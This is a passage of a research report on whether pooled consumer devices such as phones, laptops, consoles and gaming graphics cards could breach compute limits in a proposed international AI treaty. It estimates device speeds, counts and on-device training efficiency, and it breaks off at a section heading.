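# Detecting and assessing AI computing assembled from consumer devices

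## Why consumer devices matter to limits on AI training

Building a large AI model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and developers do nearly all of it in data centres on AI chips, which are processors designed mainly for AI work in such facilities. Several research groups have proposed international agreements to cap the largest of these efforts because they worry that a sufficiently capable system could cause a catastrophe. The proposals rely mostly on tracking AI chips. These chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and come from a handful of manufacturers, so a determined group of governments could plausibly locate most of them.

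Consumer devices are harder to account for than AI chips. Phones, laptops, game consoles and gaming graphics cards all contain processors that can do some of the same arithmetic as AI chips, and people own billions of these devices. Making many separate devices work on one computing job is called pooling. If pooling worked well enough, a limit that governments enforce by tracking AI chips could fail even if every AI chip were accounted for.

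### What the limits count

A current AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers. Training repeatedly adjusts those numbers to make the model better at its task. Inference means running a trained model, as when a chatbot answers a question. Both consist of simple operations on decimal numbers, called floating-point operations, or FLOP. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), so a slow collection of chips can reach the same total as a fast one if it runs for long enough.

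The usual unit of speed is the H100-equivalent, named after Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. One H100-equivalent is 990 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, which uses sixteen binary digits for each number. That is the chip's peak speed under ideal conditions. Actual jobs run slower because processors sit idle while they wait for data or for one another. Effective computing is the part of peak speed that advances a given AI job after all such losses, which may be very large for devices that weren't built to work together.

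Limits on AI training count operations because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. People who draft limits would rather restrict those abilities directly. Scher and Thiergart (2024) call the computing used in a model's main training "a highly imperfect proxy for risk" in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey of ways to check compliance. They still use this measure, partly because so much existing policy does.

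Limiting the number of operations used to train AI means keeping count of the chips that perform them. Chips are easier to monitor than software, which is easy to copy, because they depend on a few suppliers. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them. It also cites a count by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. A similar record for phones would probably be very hard to compile.

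### The 2025 draft agreement

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in disaster, published a full draft treaty. MIRI's plain-language *Summary* (2026), published in May 2026, restates the original numerical limits. The proposal appeared again in conference proceedings in July 2026, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026).

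The draft proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, with an international technical body to carry out the checks. Developers would have to report any training run above 10^22 FLOP (a one followed by 22 zeros), and the technical body could then monitor the run and pause it. Any run above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. Further training of an existing model would have a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP. MIRI notes that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP, starting with GPT-4, so the proposed ban would begin well below what leading companies were already doing.

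A limit on total training computation is hard to enforce directly because the total is known only once the run is over. The draft therefore adds a speed limit, under which any set of chips above 16 H100-equivalents must be in a facility that its government has declared and that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares this amount of hardware to a well-funded university lab's cluster. The speed limit is meant to ensure that anyone who stays below it would need an impractically long time to break the training limit. The table gives these times at peak speed. Its second column uses MIRI's rough estimate that one H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware.

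| H100-equivalents | Consumer PCs with the same peak speed | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3–10 | 117 days | 32 years |
| 16 | 48–160 | 7 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 300–1,000 | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 3,000–10,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 30,000–100,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours |

A forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP would take about 32 H100-equivalents a full year, or between 100 and 320 home computers at the same ratio. The true number would be higher because no pool runs at peak speed, but people disagree about how much higher. If a pool used only a hundredth of its peak speed (a figure chosen for illustration), the run would need roughly 10,000 to 32,000 computers, which is still a tiny share of the machines in private hands.

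As worded, the draft would cover such a pool. Its definition of AI chips begins with circuits designed primarily for AI, but its examples include graphics processors in general and the neural processors in many recent phones and laptops. The definition also covers hardware that its makers did not intend for AI but that someone can effectively repurpose. The drafters acknowledge that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, so they rely on total speed. Chips need monitoring if their owner could configure them to train or run AI and their combined speed exceeds the limit.

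The definition of a cluster is just as broad. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between separate machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), or if someone has networked them to perform work together.

The 25 Gbit/s threshold for bandwidth, the amount of data that can move per second, is a compromise. The drafters wanted it high enough that ordinary people would not cross it by accident, and 25 Gbit/s is faster than internet connections outside data centres. They also wanted it low enough to hinder anyone who splits a training run among many sets of chips, each small enough to escape declaration. However, the drafters justify the figure by comparing it with a single connection, while the definition adds up the bandwidth between all the machines. About 250 homes with 100 Mbit/s connections reach 25 Gbit/s between them. Adding up bandwidth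 this way might matter for households whose computers merely exchange files, but it hardly matters for a deliberate pool, since the clause on performing work together applies at any bandwidth.

The draft refers to "aggregate effective computing capacity", but the calculation adds up the rated peak speed of each chip, with no deduction for slow links or idle time. A thousand phones would therefore count as much as a rack of AI chips with the same total rated speed, however poorly the phones worked together. Because being in the same place is sufficient by itself, a large office or an electronics warehouse could also qualify without anyone there training anything. The drafters describe their numbers as best guesses and leave a more precise definition of AI chips to an annex, so negotiators may resolve these problems later. Somebody would still have to decide how to treat consumer hardware,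 which the present text covers only by implication.

MIRI presents the thresholds as a way to prevent the training of superintelligence while leaving out most household and personal use. The draft exempts households because they own too little computing, whatever type of device they own. The exemption can therefore last only while a small amount of computing remains harmless, which is not guaranteed. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls about threefold each year as methods improve, so a training run that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need only about 1,000 two years later. At that rate, the computing needed falls by a factor of 81 in four years, and a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would then take about 1.2 × 10^22. That is barely over the reporting line and about nine days' work for 16 H100-equivalents at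 peak speed. The drafters recognize that widespread consumer computers will become dangerous at some point, which is one of their reasons for wanting to restrict research as well as hardware.

### What earlier studies left open

Scher and Thiergart, who work on verification, discuss pooling consumer hardware in an appendix on the difficulty of defining AI chips. They write that if someone could pool gaming cards well enough to carry out a training run, it would pose major problems for a verification regime, and that reducing this risk could in turn pose major problems for privacy. They cite cryptocurrency mining as a precedent for pooling. However, they expect that attempts to gather large amounts of consumer computing "would likely be detectable via whistleblowers or state intelligence".

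Much depends on that reassurance, but Scher and Thiergart give it in a single sentence, without evidence, and do not say how large an attempt would have to be or what an intelligence service would look for. It also fits poorly with their argument that a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 AI chips if it already had the chips. They conclude from this that governments should track chips from the factory instead of hoping to find secret data centres. Governments largely cannot do the same for consumer devices, because so many are already in private hands and shops sell more every day. They would have to rely mainly on detection in the case where Scher and Thiergart give the least reason to trust it.

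A large enough project may still be discovered, because it needs people, money and equipment, and any of these can reveal it. But a whistleblower has to understand what the project is doing, and that seems more likely in a warehouse full of newly bought graphics cards than among thousands of people who have each installed a program at home.

Inefficiency would not necessarily stop a state from training AI on consumer devices. Scher and Thiergart consider a well-resourced state, which they say could easily afford a run that costs 30 per cent more because it is spread over 20 data centres. Whether a state would accept efficiency losses of 90 or 99 per cent presumably depends on its alternatives. Scher and Thiergart leave the question of which chips should count as AI chips to future work. For now, they use the criteria in US export controls, which are based on total performance, performance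 density and whether the seller markets the chip for data centres.

Research so far has not directly addressed the problem. Koopmanschap and Barten, writing in July 2026, compared eight proposals for international agreements and asked at what point enforcement would fail as the computing needed for a dangerous model decreases. They analyzed only AI accelerators and left to further research whether consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors could be used to violate an agreement.

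This narrower scope is a reasonable way to keep a paper manageable, but some of the paper's more hopeful findings depend on it. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that governments can control new chips because so few companies make them, and that the search for hidden chips is then needed only when an agreement begins. Consumer devices would keep reaching uncontrolled buyers, so the search would have to continue for as long as shops sold them. Koopmanschap and Barten also say they are confident in monitored facilities partly because they leave out general-purpose chips that lack built-in security. Even within their scope, they expect that detecting hidden capacity will be the first part of enforcement to fail as sites get smaller.

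### Being noticed and being useful

Discussions of consumer hardware tend to conflate two questions: whether anyone would notice a large pool of devices, and whether the pool would be useful for training. A building full of game consoles might be conspicuous but nearly useless for training, while a smaller set of powerful graphics cards might be useful and attract little attention. Finding a pool therefore does not show that it threatens an agreement, and showing that a pool could train a model does not show that its owner could keep it secret.

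The less efficiently pooled devices train, the more of them a given run needs, and more devices leave more traces. If phones lose nearly all of their peak speed when pooled, a useful pool has to be very large, which makes it easier to detect. New training methods that cut these losses would make useful pools smaller and harder to detect. Anyone who argues both that consumer hardware is too inefficient to worry about and that a pool would be too small to detect needs to check that both claims refer to the same pool.

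The draft agreement treats consumer devices differently depending on whether they are gathered or dispersed. Gathered devices have been brought together in one or a few buildings. The operator has to acquire, house and power them, but can connect them with fast cables and control what each one does. Dispersed devices stay with their owners and work together over the internet. The operator doesn't need to buy or house them, but has to rely on home internet connections, and the owners may switch the devices off at any moment. The agreement covers gathered devices once they exceed 16 H100-equivalents in one place, whatever they are doing. For dispersed devices, the most important clause covers chips networked to perform work together. To apply it, an inspector would have to know what the devices are doing as well as where they are.

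Inference makes that harder to establish. The draft leaves people free to run existing models, and Scher and Thiergart observe that an ordinary laptop can already run small ones. A graphics card running AI calculations in someone's home is therefore no sign of a violation, and the same may be true of many cards running at once.

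## How much computing consumer devices contain

The draft agreement adds up rated peak speeds, so the number of consumer devices needed to reach its limit is the limit divided by the speed of one device. If a phone has a rated peak speed of 4 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, about 250 such phones match the 990 trillion FLOP/s of one H100, and about 4,000 match the draft's limit of 16 H100s.

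Finding the right speed to use in the division is harder than doing the division. Manufacturers rarely publish a consumer product's 16-bit peak speed. They publish speeds for other kinds of arithmetic, which are usually higher, so a reader who treats the headline number as the 16-bit speed can be wrong by a factor of sixteen.

### Current devices

The table covers products on sale in 2025 or 2026 and includes the H100 for comparison. Prices are US list prices from 2025, except for the H100's, which is its release price.

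| Device | 16-bit peak speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Power | Price | Number per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship phone (iPhone 17 Pro) | 5–10 | 12 GB | 77 GB/s | 5–10 W | $1,099 | 100–200 |
| Mid-range phone (rough estimate) | 1–2 | 8 GB | 25–50 GB/s | 3–5 W | $300–500 | 500–1,000 |
| Laptop with built-in graphics (MacBook Pro, M5 chip) | 15 | 16 GB | 153 GB/s | 25 W | $1,599 | 66 |
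| Console (PlayStation 5) | 21 | 16 GB | 448 GB/s | 200 W | $550 | 48 |
| Top gaming card (Nvidia RTX 5090) | 210 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | 575 W | $1,999 | 4.7 |
| Nvidia H100 | 990 | 80 GB | 3,350 GB/s | 700 W | $34,000 | 1 |

Some of these numbers are more reliable than others. Nvidia publishes full specifications for its cards, and *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), which tested nine Nvidia processors, lists the same memory sizes for the RTX 5090 and the H100. The H100's price comes from Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Sony gives the PlayStation's speed in 32-bit arithmetic, and the console's graphics processor is twice as fast in 16-bit. The laptop figure is an extrapolation from enthusiasts' tests of a closely related phone chip, which reached about 1.5 trillion FLOP/s per graphics core. The M5 has ten such cores. The power figures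 for phones and laptops are rough estimates of what they draw under sustained load. The mid-range phone row is the least reliable, because makers of cheaper phone chips seldom publish a comparable speed.

Even a well-known phone can have several defensible speed estimates. HMC-Tech's unofficial specification list, *Apple 6-Core A19 Pro Full Specs*, rates the iPhone 17 Pro's graphics processor at 4.98 trillion FLOP/s in the standard 16-bit format and 9.95 trillion in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that AI developers favour because it covers a wider range of values. The enthusiasts' tests would put six cores at around 9 trillion, so the higher figure is probably more accurate.

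The phone also contains a Neural Engine, a separate processor for AI. Argmax's *iPhone 17 On-Device Inference Benchmarks* measured the older iPhone 16 Pro's Neural Engine at more than 15 trillion FLOP/s, against a theoretical maximum of 17.5 trillion, during a short burst of inference in which the phone transcribed ten minutes of speech. Apple's *Accelerate your machine learning workloads with the M5 and A19 GPUs* presents the graphics processor as the part for training as well as inference, so the table counts only the graphics processor. However, the draft's definition of AI chips also names neural processors. An inspector who added both would get about 27 trillion FLOP/s per phone, assuming the newer Neural Engine is no slower, and would need fewer than 40 phones to match an H100, compared with 200 using the lowest rating.

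Apple's A20 Pro chip, introduced in September 2026, has 50 per cent more memory bandwidth and 40 per cent faster graphics than its predecessor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Apple A20 Pro powers iPhone Duo, 18 Pro*. Apple also says that it does 8-bit calculations twice as fast, but that doesn't show how much faster it does 16-bit ones. If 16-bit speed rose by the same 40 per cent as graphics, about 70 of the new phones would match an H100. The memory stayed at 12 GB, according to El Balad's *قفزة من آبل.. هاتف iPhone 18 Pro القابل للطي يكتسح اختبارات الأداء*, and the price rose by $100.

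### Why advertised speeds mislead

Sellers of consumer devices usually state AI performance in TOPS, trillions of operations per second. The unit doesn't specify the kind of operation, so comparing ratings can be misleading. An H100 is nearly five times as fast as Nvidia's RTX 5090 on the same kind of operation, even though the RTX 5090 is advertised at 3,352 TOPS, compared with 990 trillion FLOP/s for the H100.

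Much of the gap arises because the advertised total includes operations that the chip skips. Nvidia's chips can run faster when software has set two of every four numbers in a model to zero, because they skip the multiplications by zero. Most training doesn't use this method, so the figure should be halved, to 1,676.

The advertised figure also counts operations on 4-bit numbers, which can take only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI notes that halving the length of the numbers roughly doubles a chip's speed. Going from 4-bit to 16-bit therefore divides the remaining figure by four, which leaves 419.

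The last correction applies only to gaming cards. AI arithmetic consists largely of multiplying pairs of numbers and adding the products to a running total. When training models, developers normally keep that total in 32-bit form because small rounding errors add up over billions of steps. Nvidia's gaming cards run at half speed when they do this, while the H100 runs at full speed. This lowers the RTX 5090's speed to about 210 trillion FLOP/s, a sixteenth of the advertised figure.

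Phone and laptop makers more often quote speeds for 8-bit integers, whole numbers with 256 possible values. Apple's figure of 35 trillion operations per second (TOPS) for the iPhone 16 Pro's Neural Engine is exactly twice the 17.5 trillion FLOP/s that Argmax gives as its 16-bit maximum. Some laptop makers quote the combined speed of the main, graphics and neural processors, although few programs use all three at full speed at once.

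Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines an H100-equivalent by 8-bit speed because leading companies now use 8-bit formats widely for inference and also for training. The H100 runs twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, reaching 1,979 trillion operations per second, and most AI chips give the same H100-equivalent whether it is defined by 8-bit or 16-bit speed. But dividing a phone's 8-bit speed by an H100's 16-bit speed makes the phone look twice as powerful as it is.

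### Total Processing Performance

US export controls have to compare chips that work in different formats, and they do so with a measure called Total Processing Performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip can perform per second. The formula doubles it because each step contains two operations. The bit length is the length of the numbers that the chip multiplies. The rule excludes operations that the chip skips because a number is zero, and takes the highest result among the formats that the chip supports. Advertised TOPS normally count the multiplication and the addition separately, so TPP is the advertised TOPS, excluding skipped operations, times the bit length.

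The RTX 5090 has a TPP of 6,704, whether calculated as 1,676 TOPS in 4-bit times 4 or 419 TOPS in 16-bit times 16. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, or 2.4 times as much. The graphics processor of the iPhone 17 Pro performs 19.9 TOPS in 8-bit, which gives a TPP of 159, so about 100 phones have the TPP of one H100. The formula removes the two tricks that most inflate advertised figures. The RTX 5090's TPP is also well above 4,800, the main threshold in the American rule of October 2023, even though Nvidia sells the card for games.

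TPP ignores the bit length of the running total, so it rates the RTX 5090 at twice the speed the card reaches in ordinary 16-bit training. It also ignores memory and the links between chips, which often matter more than arithmetic. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* uses TPP for most of its projections but uses memory bandwidth to estimate how many AI researchers a company could run. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a new index from November 2026 that includes memory and communication between chips. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while plain 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

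TPP doesn't count memory, and every device in the table is closer to the H100 in memory than in arithmetic. An iPhone 17 Pro has 1/200 to 1/100 of the H100's 16-bit speed, but about 1/44 of its memory bandwidth and more than 1/7 of its memory capacity. A job limited mainly by memory bandwidth would therefore need fewer phones than the TPP comparison suggests, provided that it fits in a phone's memory.

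### What it takes to reach the limit

Multiplying the results of the same division by 16 gives the number of devices needed to reach the draft agreement's limit. It takes 76 RTX 5090s, about 770 PlayStations, about 1,060 M5 laptops, between 1,600 and 3,200 flagship phones, or between 8,000 and 16,000 mid-range phones.

At list price, 76 RTX 5090s cost about $152,000, less than a third of the roughly $500,000 that 16 H100s cost in 2025. The buyer would still need computers to put them in, and shops have often charged more than the list price. The PlayStations would cost about $420,000, and the laptops and the flagship phones well over a million dollars. Gaming cards are the only consumer product in the table that is clearly a cheap way to buy peak speed. Buying phones for this purpose makes little sense at these prices, so a pool of phones is most plausible when the phones already belong to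 other people.

### A year of sales against the world's AI chips

Manufacturers ship roughly 1.2 billion smartphones a year. At 4 trillion FLOP/s each, one year's phones would have a combined peak speed of 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or about 4.8 million H100-equivalents. That is probably too high, since most buyers choose cheaper phones than an iPhone Pro. If the average is 1.5 trillion FLOP/s, the total drops to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents.

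Gaming cards sell in far smaller numbers than phones, perhaps 40 million a year, but each has much more computing power. Few buyers choose an RTX 5090. The more popular RTX 5060 and 5070 have advertised speeds of 614 and 988 TOPS, and dividing by sixteen as before gives about 38 and 62 trillion FLOP/s. At an average of 50 trillion FLOP/s, the cards sold in a year come to about 2 million H100-equivalents. They may therefore have about as much computing power in total as the phones, in one-thirtieth as many devices. The unit sales and averages are round numbers, and either total could easily be off by a factor of two.

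Until recently, these quantities would have been large compared with the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI chips by the end of 2025, triple the total a year earlier. That implies sales of about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025, two to three times the combined total for a year's phones and gaming cards. About 16 million of the 20 million were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

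The gap is widening quickly. Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. Voronoi's *Ranked* puts that at 65.5 per cent of the total for the largest designers, which implies about 4.5 million for the quarter, close to the generous estimate for a full year of phones. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, though growth may have slowed a little. At the 2.5-fold rate, total sales would pass 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. Google's AI chips alone added 2 million in the third quarter of 2026, as much as a year's gaming cards.

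People also keep their devices for several years. If they keep them for four, and the devices in use are on average half as fast as new ones, the world's phones and gaming cards together hold between 8 and 14 million H100-equivalents. That is more than the world's AI chips held at the end of 2024, but clearly less than they hold now. Laptops and consoles would add to the total, but probably not enough to match today's AI chips.

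Consumer hardware remains relevant to a fixed limit even as its share shrinks. The draft agreement's limit is 16 H100-equivalents, and even the lower estimate for a single year's phones is more than 100,000 times that amount. Breaking the limit would take a very small fraction of the devices sold.

### Three times, three hundred times or a thousand

Published comparisons between AI chips and consumer hardware disagree widely, partly because they cover different hardware. *Compute Governance*, an essay about commodity hardware, traces much of the earlier policy work to the premise that specialised AI chips are up to a thousand times more efficient than ordinary ones. That figure is roughly right for an H100 compared with a cheap phone, but it overstates the gap between an H100 and a top gaming card by a factor of about 200.

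By contrast, MIRI's estimate that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware is too low. The ratio is 4.7 for the RTX 5090 and about 9 for the next model down, the RTX 5080, both within that range. But it is about 26 for the RTX 5060, which many more people own, and 66 for the M5 laptop. Using MIRI's ratio to calculate how many home computers match a cluster of H100s will give too low a number unless every home has a high-end gaming GPU.

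A contributor to the draft treaty gave a much wider range in an online discussion. A reader had objected to comparing H100s with consumers' main processors, arguing that owners of consumer graphics cards would run into the prohibition first. The contributor replied that H100s are probably 3 to 300 times better than most consumer laptops at AI tasks, and probably less than 10 times better than the best consumer graphics cards. The contributor knew of no good study covering a broad set of consumer devices that a treaty drafter could cite.

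In 16-bit peak speed, the range is 3.3 trillion to 330 trillion FLOP/s. The lower end is about right for an inexpensive office laptop. The upper end is hard to reach. Nvidia advertises its fastest laptop graphics at 1,824 TOPS, or about 114 trillion FLOP/s, which makes an H100 almost nine times as fast. However, the contributor was talking about AI tasks in general, and some of these depend more on memory than on arithmetic. The H100 has about 22 times the memory bandwidth of the M5 laptop.

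The contributor said that people they supervised were working on a proper comparison and might have results within a month or two. No such study seems to have appeared by December 2026. *Stanford and Together AI researchers chart edge models' performance* describes the closest published work, a comparison of laptop and data-centre hardware. The researchers ran freely available language models on both and divided each system's accuracy by the power it used. The result is relevant to whether people could move everyday AI use from data centres to laptops, but it offers little help with a limit on training because the researchers did not train any models.

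The gap may exist partly because governance researchers have seldom needed to know how much computing consumer devices contain. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* describes consumer hardware as generally outside proposed rules, and its experiments included such hardware only to check that the detection method worked on different chips.

A room with 77 RTX 5090s would exceed the draft's limit on undeclared chips even if they were all unplugged. For a training run, however, peak speeds give only the minimum number of devices needed. At 4 trillion FLOP/s each, about 8,000 phones could reach the forbidden 10^24 FLOP in a year, which is one in every 150,000 phones that manufacturers ship annually. Real phones would slow down as they heated up, wait for their memory and lose time exchanging data, so the run would need more of them, but peak speeds don't show how many more.

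## What limits a single device in AI training

No chip trains a model at its peak speed. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), H100s training language models averaged 558 trillion FLOP/s each, or 56 per cent of their peak. In *Neurograf v1* (2026), four H100s reached 48 to 52 per cent with the mid-sized models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives only 21 per cent for Nvidia's newer B300, or 18 per cent when the slow periods after restarts are included. A fair comparison for a phone or a gaming card is therefore an AI chip running at about a fifth to a half of its peak speed.

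### Memory capacity

Developers call the numbers in a model its parameters. Running a model mainly requires storing the parameters, which take up two bytes each in 16-bit form. Training requires several more numbers for every parameter. The most common method needs:

- 2 bytes for the parameter;
- 2 bytes for its gradient, which shows how changing the parameter would change the model's error;
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the parameter, so that rounding doesn't wipe out small adjustments;
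- 8 bytes for two running averages of past gradients, which determine the size of the next adjustment.

That makes 16 bytes per parameter, or 16 GB per billion parameters, the same rule of thumb as in *MobileFineTuner* (2025), a paper on a system for training on phones. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore needs about 112 GB. Intermediate results take up additional memory, which grows with the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the device processes at once. A recent phone has 8 to 16 GB. An H100, which is an AI chip, has 80 GB, so even AI chips have to share a model of this size.

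An app can't use all of a phone's memory. Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026) found in *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* that an iPhone 17 Pro shut down their app when the app used more than about 6 GB of the phone's 12 GB. At 16 bytes per parameter, 6 GB can hold a model with at most 375 million parameters.

One of the two main ways around this is to train less of the model. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further. A popular form, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Geyko and colleagues combined an adapter with 4-bit storage of the fixed parameters, and recalculated most intermediate results instead of storing them. Fine-tuning a model with 3 billion parameters then needed only 4.1 GB of memory. However, an adapter is useful only to someone who already has a trained model. It also reduces memory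 use much more than computation, because every step still runs through the whole model and the arithmetic falls by only about a third.

The other way is to store most of the data elsewhere. In *LLMQ*, Schultheis and Alistarh (2025) trained all the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model on a gaming card with 16 GB of memory. They stored the running averages and parameters in 16-bit form and moved nearly everything into the computer's main memory, so the card held only about two layers of the model at a time. This required 54 GB of main memory. A phone has no second, larger memory like this, only much slower flash storage.

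Training on a single device is still slow after the memory problem is solved. Schultheis and Alistarh's card processed 1,400 tokens per second. Developers often use at least 20 tokens per parameter, or 140 billion tokens for this 7-billion-parameter model, which would take the card more than three years.

### Memory bandwidth and the roofline model

A processor can calculate only as fast as numbers arrive from memory. Engineers estimate the effect with the roofline model:

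Attainable speed = the lesser of peak speed and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Operations per byte is the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it fetches from memory. Dividing the chip's peak speed by its memory bandwidth gives the threshold above which memory no longer limits its speed. For an iPhone 17 Pro, with a peak of 10 trillion FLOP/s and a bandwidth of 77 GB/s, the threshold is about 130 operations per byte. For an H100, it is 296. In *Apple Neural Engine*, Bryngelson (2026) measured 141 on the neural processor of Apple's older M1 chip.

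When a chatbot writes a reply for one user, the chip fetches every parameter from memory to produce each token. A 16-bit parameter occupies two bytes and is used in one multiplication and one addition, so the chip does one operation per byte. At that ratio, the phone reaches 0.077 trillion FLOP/s, less than 1 per cent of its peak. The H100 reaches 3.35 trillion FLOP/s, which is 44 times as fast as the phone but an even smaller share of its peak.

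Training processes many tokens together, so each parameter fetched from memory is used in more calculations. With 300 tokens, training performs about 300 operations per byte fetched, and both devices could in theory run at their peak speeds. The H100 would then be 99 times as fast. Geyko and colleagues processed up to 1,024 tokens per step on the iPhone, well past the point where memory bandwidth should limit the main calculations. Slow memory therefore limits training on phones less than it first appears, as long as the phone has enough memory to hold that many tokens.

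Memory speed still limits some parts of training. Updating the parameters, for example, involves only a few operations for each number fetched from memory. Schultheis and Alistarh saw this effect on Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer with 128 GB of relatively slow memory. In 16-bit training of a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the Spark reached 44 per cent of its peak, while a gaming card with faster memory reached 85 per cent. With 7 billion parameters, the main calculations took up more of the time, and the gap narrowed, with the Spark at 63 per cent and the gaming card at 79 per cent. They suspect that power limits also slowed the Spark.

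### Processors and software built for inference

Phones and many laptops have neural processors, which often have higher advertised speeds than the graphics processors in the same devices, but chip designers built them for inference. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute with Mobile NPU on Smartphones* (2025) describes them as specialised for low-precision arithmetic. Most also require developers to fix the sequence of calculations in advance.

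Apple's Neural Engine is poorly suited to training because it builds a model's parameters into the program it runs, and training keeps changing those parameters. Apple's public software for the engine also does not support training. Kumaresan (2026), in *Orion*, bypassed that software to train a model of 110 million parameters on an M4 Max, a chip that Apple also sells in laptops. At first, each training step spent 4.2 seconds rebuilding programs and 0.9 seconds calculating. Kumaresan cut the rebuilding to half a second, but the system still calculated at only 0.66 trillion FLOP/s, compared with the roughly 19 trillion that other developers had measured on the chip. With rebuilding time included, it averaged about 2 per cent of that measured speed. Bryngelson also trained a small network on the Neural Engine and found it no faster than the ordinary processors beside it.

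Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had more success with two Android phones in *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs*. Qualcomm's software for the phones' neural processors supported only inference calculations, so the researchers wrote the missing gradient calculation and left the rest of the training to the main processor. Their system completed a training step four times as fast as an optimised version on the main processor alone. It was also 13 to 19 times as fast as existing software for the phones' graphics processors. That software crashed on one phone in all four attempts.

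Of these limits, missing software may disappear soonest. Geyko and colleagues examined eleven software packages in August 2026 and found that only one had a fast, working version of a calculation that takes most of the time in adapter training. Apple's package contained a fast version, but it had errors and the package never used it. After the researchers repaired it, training ran 1.47 times as fast and used a third less energy. Apple's package now includes the repair, but the fast version requires matrix units, which are circuits in the graphics processor that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. The iPhone 17 Pro's chip was among the first phone chips to have them, so iPhones with earlier chips do not benefit.

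### Heat, batteries and locked systems

A phone has no fan, so heat limits how fast it can train. Geyko and colleagues' iPhone began at 166 tokens per second and lost half its speed as it heated up, mostly within minutes. It then settled at 83 to 89 tokens per second for the rest of each run, which lasted up to seven hours. Pausing after every step and training in bursts both completed less work per hour than continuous training.

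Better cooling helps. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, one phone trained a 4-billion-parameter model at about 51 tokens per second with an external cooler. Without the cooler, it had to pause repeatedly and averaged 27. An operator who gathers phones in a building could cool them all, which is hardly possible when the phones stay with their owners.

The iPhone drew about 4 watts while training, and a full charge lasted about 1.3 million tokens. An H100 running at 558 trillion FLOP/s does the same useful work in about 28 seconds. Three of the training runs ended early because the battery ran out. Manufacturers typically rate phone batteries for 800 to 1,000 full charges before they lose a fifth of their capacity. A phone that used three charges a day would reach 800 in nine months. Keeping the phone plugged in avoids most of this wear, although heat also ages batteries.

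Operating systems also limit training. The iPhone in these tests did not let an app use the graphics processor in the background, so training could continue only with the app open and the screen on. Few owners would accept that for long, though Apple could lift the restriction in an update. Android is more permissive. Consoles are more restrictive than phones, since they normally run only software the manufacturer has approved.

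### Speeds measured in practice

Geyko et al. and Zheng et al. report speeds in tokens per second. Adapter training takes about four useful operations per parameter for each token, so these speeds can be used to estimate the share of peak. For Zheng et al.'s phone, the table uses the 17 trillion FLOP/s they measured in the neural processor's fastest calculation as the peak, because they do not report Qualcomm's 16-bit peak.

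| Experiment | Device | Model and type of training | Speed | Power | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geyko and colleagues | iPhone 17 Pro | 3 billion parameters, adapter | 83–89 tokens/s | 4 W | about 10% |
| Zheng and colleagues | OnePlus 15, cooled | 4 billion, adapter | 46–51 tokens/s | 13–14 W | about 5% |
| Zheng and colleagues | OnePlus 15, no cooler | 4 billion, adapter | 27 tokens/s | not given | about 3% |
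| Kumaresan | M4 Max, neural processor | 110 million, all parameters | 0.66 trillion FLOP/s | not given | 2–3% |
| Schultheis and Alistarh | DGX Spark | 7 billion, all parameters | 1,700 tokens/s | not given | 63% |

The iPhone's result corresponds to about 1 trillion FLOP/s. At that speed, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take about 32,000 phones a year, compared with about 3,200 at their peak speed. The 32,000 figure excludes all losses from pooling and assumes that phones could train all of a model's parameters as efficiently as an adapter. None of the phone experiments tested this assumption, and the memory limit makes it doubtful for models with billions of parameters.

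### Gaming cards

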